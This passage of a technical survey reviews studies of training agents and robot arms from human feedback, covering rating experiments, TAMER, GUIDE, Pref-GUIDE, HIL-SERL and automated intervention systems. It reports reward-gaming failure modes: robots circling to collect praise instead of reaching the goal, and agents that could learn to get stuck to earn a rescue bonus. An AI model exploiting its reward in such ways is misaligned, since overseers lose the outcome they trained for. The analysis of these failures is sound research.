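In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots, including an arm reaching for a point. The participants gave 100 ratings per task on scales of their own choosing, which had 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated teacher would never do. Yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. The clips came from an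 agent that had already learned the task from its ordinary reward, so here too the participants didn't have to help an agent find the goal. Muslimani and Taylor also found similar results with human and simulated teachers when 12 people helped train an agent to swing up and balance a pole.

People can also be inconsistent with themselves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined scores that 50 people gave while watching agents play a bowling game, search for treasure and play hide and seek. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour, and most people's scores showed no clear relation to what the agent was doing. If a person's standards drift over time, scores given close together will share the same error. A simulated teacher that makes an independent error on each label does not reproduce this pattern.

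## Experiments in which people give feedback as the agent acts

A person who scores an agent as it acts can't pause to compare clips, and each score changes what the agent does next. In early studies of this kind, people didn't give rewards in the way that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to use them.

### What people do with a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. At any moment, a person could drag the mouse to give feedback as a number between −1 and 1, and could attach it to an object such as the bowl. All but one of the participants taught the robot the task.

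The instructions described these messages as feedback on what Sophie had done. But 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which could only be a hint to use it next. Q-learning cannot represent a hint, so it credits the reward to Sophie's last action. The researchers planned a new version with a separate mouse button for guidance.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards people gave were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped criticising because she seemed to ignore it.

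People gave more feedback as the session went on, though the researchers had expected them to give less. Participants averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many were giving about one per action. Some explained that they had noticed their feedback was working. This is some evidence against rapid fatigue, but participants could stop whenever they liked, so we can infer little from it about people who have to keep going.

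### TAMER: predicting what the person will approve of

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict what feedback a person would give each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest prediction. It ignores the environment's reward. It also doesn't add up future feedback (equivalent to a discount factor of 0), because a person who praises an action has presumably already considered where it leads.

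The agent still has to determine which action a person was reacting to. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. In one of their tasks, Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so they spread the credit for each key press over the roughly three actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

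Mountain Car has a sparse reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. Knox and Stone had nineteen people train agents for 20 episodes at a time, and compared these agents with ones that learned from the sparse reward using Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. The human-trained agents did better for the first five episodes. After that, a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for 20 episodes did about as well. Human feedback therefore saved a few episodes in this task, but the agent could learn without it.

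The results also depended on the trainer. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone ranked the trainers by these same results, so some of the difference between the two groups is luck. Technical knowledge didn't seem to matter, as the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

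In Tetris, nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The strongest methods that didn't use a human trainer learned nothing for at least the first 100 games, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

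A later version, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018), used a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from images. After 15 minutes of human feedback, it outperformed people at the Atari game *Bowling*. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes the first use of TAMER on a physical robot, which learned to navigate in response to a person.

### Eight ways to combine the two signals

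Agents learned faster at first from human feedback but performed better in the end with the environment's reward, so the obvious next step was to use both. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) took the feedback predictors from two trained TAMER agents, one of average quality and one the best of 19. They tested eight ways of using a predictor to help Sarsa learn Mountain Car over 500 episodes. The table compares the results, using the better of two settings for Sarsa's starting estimates, with those of the best version of Sarsa alone.

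| How the agent used predicted feedback | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|
| Added to the value estimates only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best |
| Let the TAMER agent choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
| Added to the environment's reward, with a fading weight | Better than Sarsa |
| Added permanently to the value estimates | Better than Sarsa |
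| Used to set the starting value estimates | Not consistently better |
| Converted into a potential for reward shaping | Little effect |
| Offered "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer's predictor, much worse with the average one |
| Added as an extra input to the learner | Worse |

The two best methods use the human signal only to choose actions, without changing the reward, as Akinola and colleagues later did with brain signals. The person's influence shrank by 2% per episode, so about 13% remained after 100 episodes. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, also conclude from earlier work that treating feedback as information about the policy works better than adding it to the reward.

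The weak result for potential-based shaping suggests that people's feedback mostly ranks the actions available in a state and contains little information about which states are better. But these people had been training a TAMER agent, which can't use information about states, and they may have adapted their feedback to it.

Most of the successful combinations also ended with better performance than Sarsa reached with twice as many episodes. This is stronger evidence than a faster start, but it comes from two people's feedback on one task. Knox and Stone tried four to six weights for each method that needed one and reported the best. They expected human feedback to be most useful when an agent gets no reward until it reaches a goal at the end of a complicated path, but they didn't test such a task.

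### Why long-run approval can keep an agent from its goal

TAMER uses only immediate feedback, so the trainer has to judge every kind of decision. An agent that planned for future feedback might infer the goal and find its own way there. Knox and Stone (2014) tested whether this works with real trainers in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

In an experiment by Knox and Stone, people recruited online trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest path took 19 steps. They pressed a key to give feedback of +1 or −1, which was the robot's only reward. Each person trained a robot with a randomly assigned discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended after five successes or 300 steps.

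Robots that gave more weight to future reward did worse. Significantly more robots reached the goal all five times with a discount factor of 0 than with a discount factor of 1 (p = 0.0006), even though the two groups had only 10 and 7 people. This happened because of the generosity that Thomaz and colleagues had noticed, which can let a robot earn more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone found that 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who gave mostly criticism, gave more praise than criticism along at least one loop.

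A short calculation shows why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose a person gives +1 for every step towards the goal, and the robot can also find a loop that earns 0.5 per step on average. With $n$ steps to go, walking to the goal and circling are worth

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.5}{1 - \gamma}$$

respectively, so circling is better whenever $\gamma^n > 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is true within six steps of the goal, so the robot would approach the water and then turn back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is true within 68 steps, which covers the whole maze.

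The Mountain Car data confirmed that the problem was the objective, not a failure to learn. Knox and Stone had new agents maximise the feedback from the 19 earlier trainers at different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, yet each collected more predicted approval than with a discount factor of 0.

Some trainers adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism than praise, and the trainers whose robots did reach the goal were relatively critical. One person training a robot at 0.9 commented that only the punishment key seemed to have much effect. But a method that works only if people learn to withhold praise isn't very practical for untrained users.

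Knox and Stone found a better remedy by no longer treating the goal as the end of the task. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and continued to count future feedback, so arriving no longer cut that feedback off. In a new experiment with 107 people, robots with any discount factor below 1 did about equally well.

Giving more weight to future rewards had the benefits the researchers had hoped for. They took the robots that had learned the task and started them from each of ten squares off the usual path. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. The comparison isn't clean, because some robots may have seen more of the maze during training, but it suggests that the robots that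 gave more weight to future rewards had learned something about where the goal was.

This success depended on the maze having only 30 squares. The robot could recalculate all their values about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone replaced this with a search that concentrated on nearby squares, the robot's first trip to the goal took an average of 272 steps instead of 93. They think praise made the squares the robot had already visited look better than unvisited ones, whose estimated value was still zero, so it kept returning to them. This is a serious problem for long-horizon tasks, where most states are unvisited at first. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) still considered TAMER better at many complex tasks than any method that planned for future human reward.

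### Human preferences against the true reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had more success with agents that maximise a long-run sum of human approval. While an agent trained, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and the agent maximised a reward learned from their choices. The researchers compared this agent with agents that received the task's true reward.

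On simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. For a four-legged walker, human comparisons worked much better than comparisons computed from the true reward. The researchers attribute this to asking people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright.

Human feedback had mixed results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, agents trained on comparisons did worse than those trained on the score. In *Q\*bert*, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the racing game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little chance to learn what earns points, whereas people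 rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

*Enduro* is the closest of these tasks to the sparse-reward problem, and people helped there by supplying what amounts to a dense reward. However, the researchers note that deep Q-learning achieves comparable results from the score alone.

### GUIDE: ten minutes of feedback from 50 people

Most studies of live feedback have involved fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithms. They trained agents in three simulated tasks:

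- In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze for a treasure and sees only the areas it has already explored.
- In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch an opponent that moves away when the agent gets close.
- In a version of *Bowling*, it chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it.

Both maze tasks have sparse rewards. The agent gets 10 for reaching its target and −1 for every step. An episode of Find Treasure lasts at most 15 seconds, and the recordings contain two data points per second, which suggests a horizon of at most about 30 decisions. The agent only picks the next place to go, and a separate planner takes it there.

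Instead of pressing keys, people moved the mouse up and down a scale to show how well the agent was doing. This gave a score from −1 to 1 at every step, which the system added to the environment's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

In ten minutes, one person gave about 1,200 scores. A neural network learned to predict these scores from the agent's observations and actions, then replaced the person for another ten minutes of training. The agent learned with DDPG, and the main baseline was DDPG with only the environment's reward.

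GUIDE meets all the conditions under which Knox and Stone's robots went in circles. Its episodes end at the goal, it treats human approval as reward and its discount factor is 0.99. The scale of the rewards probably prevented the problem. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a person can add at most 1, so the agent can't accumulate positive reward by circling, however generous the person is. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 10, which makes it worthwhile unless the person is very critical along the way.

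#### How much the feedback helped

In the two maze tasks, agents with human feedback had success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents with only the sparse reward, and reached the reward-only agents' level in half the training time. The reward-only agents did learn, unlike those in Akinola and colleagues' pillar task. The experiment ended after 20 minutes, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up. In *Bowling*, where every roll earns points, feedback made little difference.

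The 30-point figure may apply only to the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests. Zhang and colleagues plot results separately for this group and for all 50 people. They report a lead of 50 points over a version of Deep TAMER, then a lead of up to 40 points over the same baseline for the full group. They describe the full group's lead over the sparse reward only as large.

The comparison with Deep TAMER is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to continuous actions and gave it the same amount of human time. But it learned from good-or-bad key presses instead of a sliding scale, did not use the environment's reward and was based only on immediate feedback. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

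Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a dense reward, written by experts, for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was visible. They describe this as an upper bound for their method because it has no noise or delay. Agents trained by the top 15 people came closer to it than agents trained by the full group. As in several of the experiments with simulated teachers, someone who could write this reward wouldn't have needed a person's feedback.

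#### Did people help the agent explore?

To find out why feedback helped, Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly agents uncovered the maze in Find Treasure. After two minutes of training, the guided agents uncovered it faster than the reward-only agents. They kept this lead during the first ten minutes, but later the two groups explored at similar rates.

Exploration here means searching a place, which an agent could do efficiently by following a policy it has already learned. The measurement shows that people taught the agents to search sooner, which is a large part of the task, but not that the agents tried a wider range of behaviour while learning. The comparison also used the top 15 trainers and only five reward-only runs.

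It is also unclear how much the network that replaced the person contributed. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which its predictions look sensible, but they didn't test continuing after ten minutes with the sparse reward alone. The guided agents might have kept most of their lead without the network.

#### Delay and differences between people

Zhang and colleagues corrected for reaction time by shifting every score back by a fixed amount, two seconds in *Bowling* and one second in the mazes. They chose these values by trying the system themselves and used them for all participants. At two data points per second, this correction would have assigned every score to the wrong step for a participant who reacted half a second more slowly than the researchers. TAMER spreads credit over several recent actions, which is less precise but tolerates differences in reaction time better.

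Before the experiment, each person took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time, mental rotation of shapes and memory for a maze's layout. People with higher overall scores trained better agents. Mental rotation and a similar test of fitting shapes together were the best predictors, and people with faster reactions did better in Hide-and-Seek. Because the tests came first, these correlations are better evidence of real differences between trainers than the ranking of TAMER's trainers by their own results.

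The strength of the relationship is uncertain. The preprint gives a Pearson correlation of 7.522 with a p-value of 0.001, but a correlation can't be greater than 1. If the p-value is right and the calculation includes all 50 people, the correlation should be about 0.45. A misplaced decimal point doesn't explain the error, because a correlation of 0.7522 would have a far smaller p-value. With six tests and three tasks, one or two of the individual relationships could also be due to chance.

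Zhang and colleagues limited feedback to ten minutes per task, with breaks between tasks, and did not measure fatigue. Their results therefore don't show how good people's feedback would be after an hour.

### From raw scores to preferences

In GUIDE, the network that replaces the person learns to reproduce that person's scores, which is difficult because the scores were so inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE*, which documented the problem, reuses the recordings of the 50 people to look for a better replacement.

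The researchers attribute the inconsistency to people raising their standards. Early in training, a person might praise an agent just for moving around the maze, but later expect it to head for the treasure. But inattention or random mouse movements would also produce different scores for similar moments, so the inconsistency alone doesn't establish that standards rise.

If a person's standards drift, learning from their raw scores can reverse their judgement. Suppose that in the second minute someone gives 0.1 when the agent stands still and 0.5 when it searches a new corridor. By the ninth minute they have become stricter and give −0.5 for standing still and −0.1 for searching, though they still prefer searching by the same margin. If the agent mostly stood still early on and mostly searched later, a network that learns average scores may rate standing still at about 0.1 and searching at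 about −0.1.

*Pref-GUIDE* compares only scores given close together. It turns each run of ten consecutive scores, which covers five seconds, into 45 pairs. The moment with the higher score in each pair counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. A network then learns a reward from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. Ten minutes of scores yield more than 10,000 different pairs, but all the information in them comes from the original 1,200 scores.

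The researchers took the agents that people had trained in GUIDE and trained them further without a person, for 50 minutes in the mazes and 15 minutes in *Bowling*. For the top 15 trainers, agents did better in all three tasks with the reward learned from pairs than with the one learned from raw scores. Performance fell when the researchers drew pairs from the whole session instead of five-second windows, which supports the idea that scores are more consistent over short periods. It also fell when they removed the ties.

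For all 50 trainers, comparing pairs of nearby scores did slightly worse than using raw scores in Find Treasure. These comparisons can correct for slow changes in a person's standards, but not for inattention.

#### What pooling people changed

To deal with unreliable trainers, the researchers combined feedback from all 50 people. Each person's network compares every pair of moments, including those from other people's sessions, and the label is the share of networks that rate the first moment higher. If 35 of the 50 networks do, for example, the label is 0.7. A new network then learns a reward from these labels.

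Agents trained with this reward did best in every task, and it no longer mattered much whether they had started with one of the top 15 trainers. In both maze tasks they beat the dense reward written by experts, so that reward was not really an upper bound. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced the vote shares with a yes or no, which shows that the size of the majority was useful information. In the mazes, voting also beat training a single network on everyone's pairs, where conflicting judgements about similar moments can cancel out.

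Voting requires much more human time, however. The individual rewards used ten minutes of feedback per agent, while the pooled reward used ten minutes from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours in total. A fairer test would compare pooling with one or two attentive people giving feedback for the same total time, though fatigue might then become a problem. But a pooled reward can train any number of agents on the same task, which would reduce the human time needed per agent.

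The 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests made up 30% of the group, and their networks cast between 29.9% and 31.0% of the winning votes, depending on the task. The researchers take this as a sign that no group dominated. But it also means that high scorers' networks agreed with the majority hardly more often than low scorers' networks did, which is surprising if high scorers give better feedback. Their advantage may have been better timing while the agent was learning, which would affect the agent directly but might matter less once a network had averaged over many feedback scores.

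## Physical robots trained with human takeovers

A physical robot cannot practise faster than real time. At ten decisions per second, the 5 million steps that Laidlaw and colleagues allowed PPO in simulation would take almost six days of non-stop movement, plus the time to put everything back after each attempt. A robot arm makes a few hundred attempts in an hour or two of training. If a person can use a few seconds of steering to rescue an attempt that would otherwise fail, the robot may learn more from those seconds than from hours of unaided practice.

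Researchers can choose between longer robot practice and closer human supervision. The sock-collecting arm of Torne and colleagues practised for 20 hours with only occasional human comparisons. Robots trained with takeovers typically practise for an hour or two, but an operator watches the whole time.

### HIL-SERL step by step

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that many later studies extend or use as a baseline. It trains one or two robot arms on tasks such as plugging a memory card into a computer, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys.

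The reward comes from a success detector, which the operator trains first. The operator steers the arm through the task about ten times with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and twists in every direction, and presses a button when the task is complete. This takes about five minutes and yields roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A neural network learns to use camera images to tell them apart, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 when the network detects success and 0 otherwise. On a physical robot, the environment reward therefore also depends on human judgement.

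The detector is right on more than 95% of test images, which may not be enough. An attempt at the memory-card task lasts up to 100 steps, with new images at each. If the detector had even a 1% chance of mistaking failure for success at each step, independently of the other steps, 63% of full-length failed attempts would earn an undeserved reward. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of images the detector gets wrong when needed.

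Next, the operator records 20 to 30 successful demonstrations, which go into a store of human data. The robot's own experience goes into a second store. The learning algorithm, a close relative of SAC, takes half of every training batch from each store, so the few steps that lead to a reward keep their influence. In the memory-card task, the robot gathered about 32,000 steps, whereas 20 demonstrations of eight seconds contain only 1,600. If the human store held only those demonstrations, each demonstrated step would come up about 20 times as often as one of the robot's own.

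The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes over if it gets stuck or seems about to fail. Corrections go into both stores. They help because the algorithm spreads reward backwards from the goal. With the discount factor of 0.97 used here, each step of a demonstration is eventually worth 0.97 times as much as the next. A robot jammed beside the slot is in a state that the demonstrations don't contain, so it has no sign that success is near. If the operator steers it back to the demonstrated path in ten steps, the jammed state becomes worth about 0.74 times as much as the point where it rejoins the path, and the robot can learn which actions lead out.

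The operator steps in often at first, then less and less until the robot needs no help. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the agent overestimate the value of its situation, especially early in training. Presumably the agent credits its own actions with successes that only the operator could produce.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. It also completed tasks faster than policies trained by imitation, averaging 5.4 seconds instead of 9.6, because discounting rewards quicker successes more.

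Tasks with more steps did not always take longer to train. The trained policy needed about 136 steps to pass an object between two arms, and training took 2.5 hours. The timing belt task needed only 72 steps, but training took 6 hours, half of which went on resets, pauses and computation. For a longer task, assembling a shelf, Luo and colleagues trained three policies separately and linked them with scripted movements. They are unsure whether their method would work over much longer horizons.

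### What demonstrations and corrections each add

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the human input on three tasks:

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system, starting from 20 demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation only, no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |

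On the memory card and dashboard tasks, the policies trained only by imitation had about as many demonstrations and corrections as the full system. Unlike many experiments with human input, this one included a test of imitation alone. Neither the reward nor the human data was enough on its own.

Corrections helped on the first two tasks, where ten times as many demonstrations could not replace them. A skilled operator's demonstrations rarely show the mistakes a robot makes, while corrections start from those mistakes. But corrections took more human time. Recording 200 demonstrations at about ten seconds each takes 33 minutes of steering, whereas the operator who gave corrections had to watch the robot for an hour and a half or two hours.

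The robot needed no corrections to learn flipping, a fast movement that a person can hardly interrupt. It also needed none to learn to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, which it learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Each attempt lasted at most two seconds.

The experiment didn't test corrections without demonstrations, so it can't show whether the demonstrations were necessary. Later studies also usually supply both. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and then adds live corrections.

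### When the operator's corrections are poor

Operators are more reliable in some situations than in others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compared 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operators' movements were consistent when picking up the knot but varied widely where the task required precision. The researchers' method, SiLRI, imitates people where they are consistent and relies more on the reward elsewhere. It estimates the average human action $\beta(s)$ in each state and the spread $\sigma(s)$ around it, then tries to keep the robot's action $\pi(s)$ within a margin:

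$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how strict the margin is. If the robot's action falls outside it, imitation gets more weight in that state.

Zhao and colleagues trained arms on eight tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each and the same operator for every method within a task. On four of them, they tested the final policies in 15 attempts without help:

| Task | Imitation only | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
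|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% |
| Hang a knot | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% |

With 15 attempts, chance could explain the gap between 53% and 67%, but not the one between 0% and 100%. Imitation alone beat HIL-SERL on three tasks, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a larger workspace. Objects could move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. HIL-SERL uses corrections only as data for estimating returns, so it may need much more practice when the arm has further to reach.

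But imitation's success rate fell from 93% to 7% when the researchers moved the bin as the gripper approached, while SiLRI still succeeded 93% of the time. Imitation also seemed to depend more on the operator's skill. With one skilled and one unskilled operator, SiLRI averaged about 74% on the block-pushing task and varied little, while imitation averaged 63% and varied a lot. This is weak evidence, because there was only one training run per operator.

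The operators also had written rules for when to step in. They were to complete the first three to five attempts themselves, then let the robot explore even if it strayed badly. If it strayed twice in the same place, they were to step in earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, they were to perform the whole task again. Some of these "corrections" were therefore full demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake made the robot too reliant on help.

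*OHP-RL* also uses the action the robot was about to take when the operator stepped in. Training pulls the policy towards the operator's action $a_h$ and away from the rejected one. The target strength of this pull is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s, a_h) - Q(s, a_\pi))}}$$

where $a_\pi$ is the action the current policy would take. As the robot's own choice improves, the pull weakens, but only slightly. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Q-values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. Replacing the formula with a constant target of 0.5 still gave 100% success at pressing a bell, though the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4.

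The researchers compared methods on three tasks with a sparse reward:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SiLRI and OHP-RL did about equally well on the sandbag task when the operator steered the arm towards the right path. When the operator only steered it away from danger, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. A method that copies corrections closely should be hurt more by corrections that don't lead to the goal. Without the reward, though, OHP-RL's success rate at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%.

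The researchers report that learning became harder as the horizon grew, although their tasks don't isolate this effect. OHP-RL took 2.4 seconds to press the bell, 6.3 to push the ball and 7.8 to move the sandbag, but the ball also rolled unpredictably and the sandbag changed shape. They also found that tasks were harder to learn when success was difficult to recognise from the robot's observations.

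### When people step in, and how well they steer

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people with experience steering robots remotely as they supervised simulated arms on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a reference agent on each task and used its estimates of future return to judge the takeovers.

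The robot's actions looked about as good just before a takeover as at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. Its recent progress did differ, with the estimated return usually levelling off or falling before people stepped in. Participants were told to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect their instructions.

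Stalled progress also predicts takeovers only weakly. A model based on it predicted 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. That is about twice the rate for random guessing and somewhat better than the 11% for a model based on single bad actions.

People's corrections were often poor. The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. People had only two camera views and could not rotate the gripper, so they might do better with a real robot in front of them.

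The reference agent may also have underrated people's corrective actions. For example, it may undervalue a good grasp from the right because it tends to grasp from the left. By its estimates, the rest of the task would take 3.16 times as long after the average corrective action as after the best one. One small movement could hardly triple the remaining time unless the arm was already near the goal or dropped something, so some of these estimates are probably wrong.

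Because corrections were unreliable, Teegavarapu and colleagues use them mainly to guide exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the agent a bonus $b$ for each step under human control. Simply adding it to the reward would be risky, because its value would spread backwards to the mistakes that led to the takeover. The robot could then learn to get stuck in order to be rescued, much as an agent that receives too much praise learns to go in circles. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of return. One, $Q_{\text{task}}$, uses only the task's reward, and the other learns the target

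$$r + b + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

The bonus counts only at the step where it is given. In simulation, this method performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. HIL-SERL's learning method failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, but Luo and colleagues gave it more practice than that on almost every task. On three tasks with a physical arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', with nearly 30% less human effort. Only one person supervised each physical task, so we don't know how much those results depend on the operator.

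The researchers also tested whether a simulated operator would have led to the same conclusions. When the simulated operator stepped in after progress stalled, the six methods ranked in the same order as in the human experiments. The rankings were different when it stepped in at random or after single bad actions. A study with a simulated operator can therefore favour the wrong method because the operator steps in at unrealistic moments.

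### Replacing the operator

A program might be able to step in for people when a robot's progress stalls. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how close the robot is to success. The system adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, and takes over if the shortfall persists. It then searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a promising state that the robot later reached. A second policy, trained by imitation, steers the arm towards that state.

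On five tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, a 57% reduction. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, this difference could be chance. UniIntervene took over much of the timing and steering of interventions, using what it had learned from earlier human ones. The 14.6% appears to exclude the work of collecting those earlier interventions. Deng and colleagues expect the system to be less reliable in situations its memory doesn't cover, and a person still has to handle rare or dangerous failures.

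AutoSERL, described in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), needs much less human data. It replaces live corrections with rules based on one demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, the system steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In tasks with a fixed start, the system permanently stops intervening after a successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

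On five insertion and hanging tasks, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts after 8 to 35 minutes of training. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, does not use corrections. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on one task, 12% on another and none on the other three. For these tasks, guidance during practice helped far more than SERL's 19 extra demonstrations. AutoSERL also reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

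These comparisons used the same starting arrangement every time, so the demonstrated path always led to the goal, and a rule that pulls the arm back to this path gives nearly perfect corrections. If the object could be anywhere on the table, the rule might steer the arm to the wrong place. People still chose the recovery points and labelled the successes.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, tested AutoSERL on five different tasks. It succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL, and a person controlled 14% of the training steps. In their own system, a scheduler learns during training when to let the robot's policy act, when to steer the arm back to a demonstrated path and when to run a task-specific program that uses the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler regularly makes the robot act without help to check how much the policy has learned. The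 system succeeded in 90% of attempts, and a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps.

| System | What decides when to step in | Where corrections come from | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | The operator | The operator | Demonstrations, corrections, examples of success |
| UniIntervene | An estimate of stalled progress, with an operator as backup | A policy trained on earlier recoveries | Earlier interventions and some live ones |
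| AutoSERL | Distance from a demonstrated path and lack of progress | The demonstrated path | One demonstration, recovery points, success labels |
| UniIntervene++ | A scheduler that learns during training | A demonstrated path or a task-specific program | Demonstrations and rare takeovers |

All three automated systems still learn from human demonstrations or earlier interventions, so they don't show that a robot can manage without human guidance. UniIntervene++ also relies on a program that contains knowledge of the task, so judging how much the learning contributes requires knowing how well that program would do alone. All these experiments used robot arms at a fixed workstation. Deng and colleagues think longer tasks for robots that also drive around will need more varied examples of recovery and better estimates of progress.

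The reported savings in human effort also depend on how often the operator steps in when using the baseline. When Deng and colleagues trained HIL-SERL to wipe a whiteboard, a person controlled 30.5% of steps. In a later study from the same research group, Lin and colleagues reported 63.1% for wiping a whiteboard, but the success rate was 85% in both studies. The set-ups may have differed, but if an operator steps in more than necessary, any automated replacement will appear to save more effort.

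## Methods that solve sparse-reward tasks without a person in training

In most of the experiments so far, the agent without human help explored at random, so its failure shows only that the task is hard for a weak explorer. When Santaniello and colleagues used a baseline that could learn from its failed attempts, the baseline solved the task alone, and brain signals only sped up early training. Several other methods learn from sparse rewards, or from no reward at all, without human feedback during training. Each needs something that a random explorer doesn't, such as an exact description of the goal or a model trained on recordings of people, and some of these requirements still bring in human knowledge.

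### Turning a failed reach into a success

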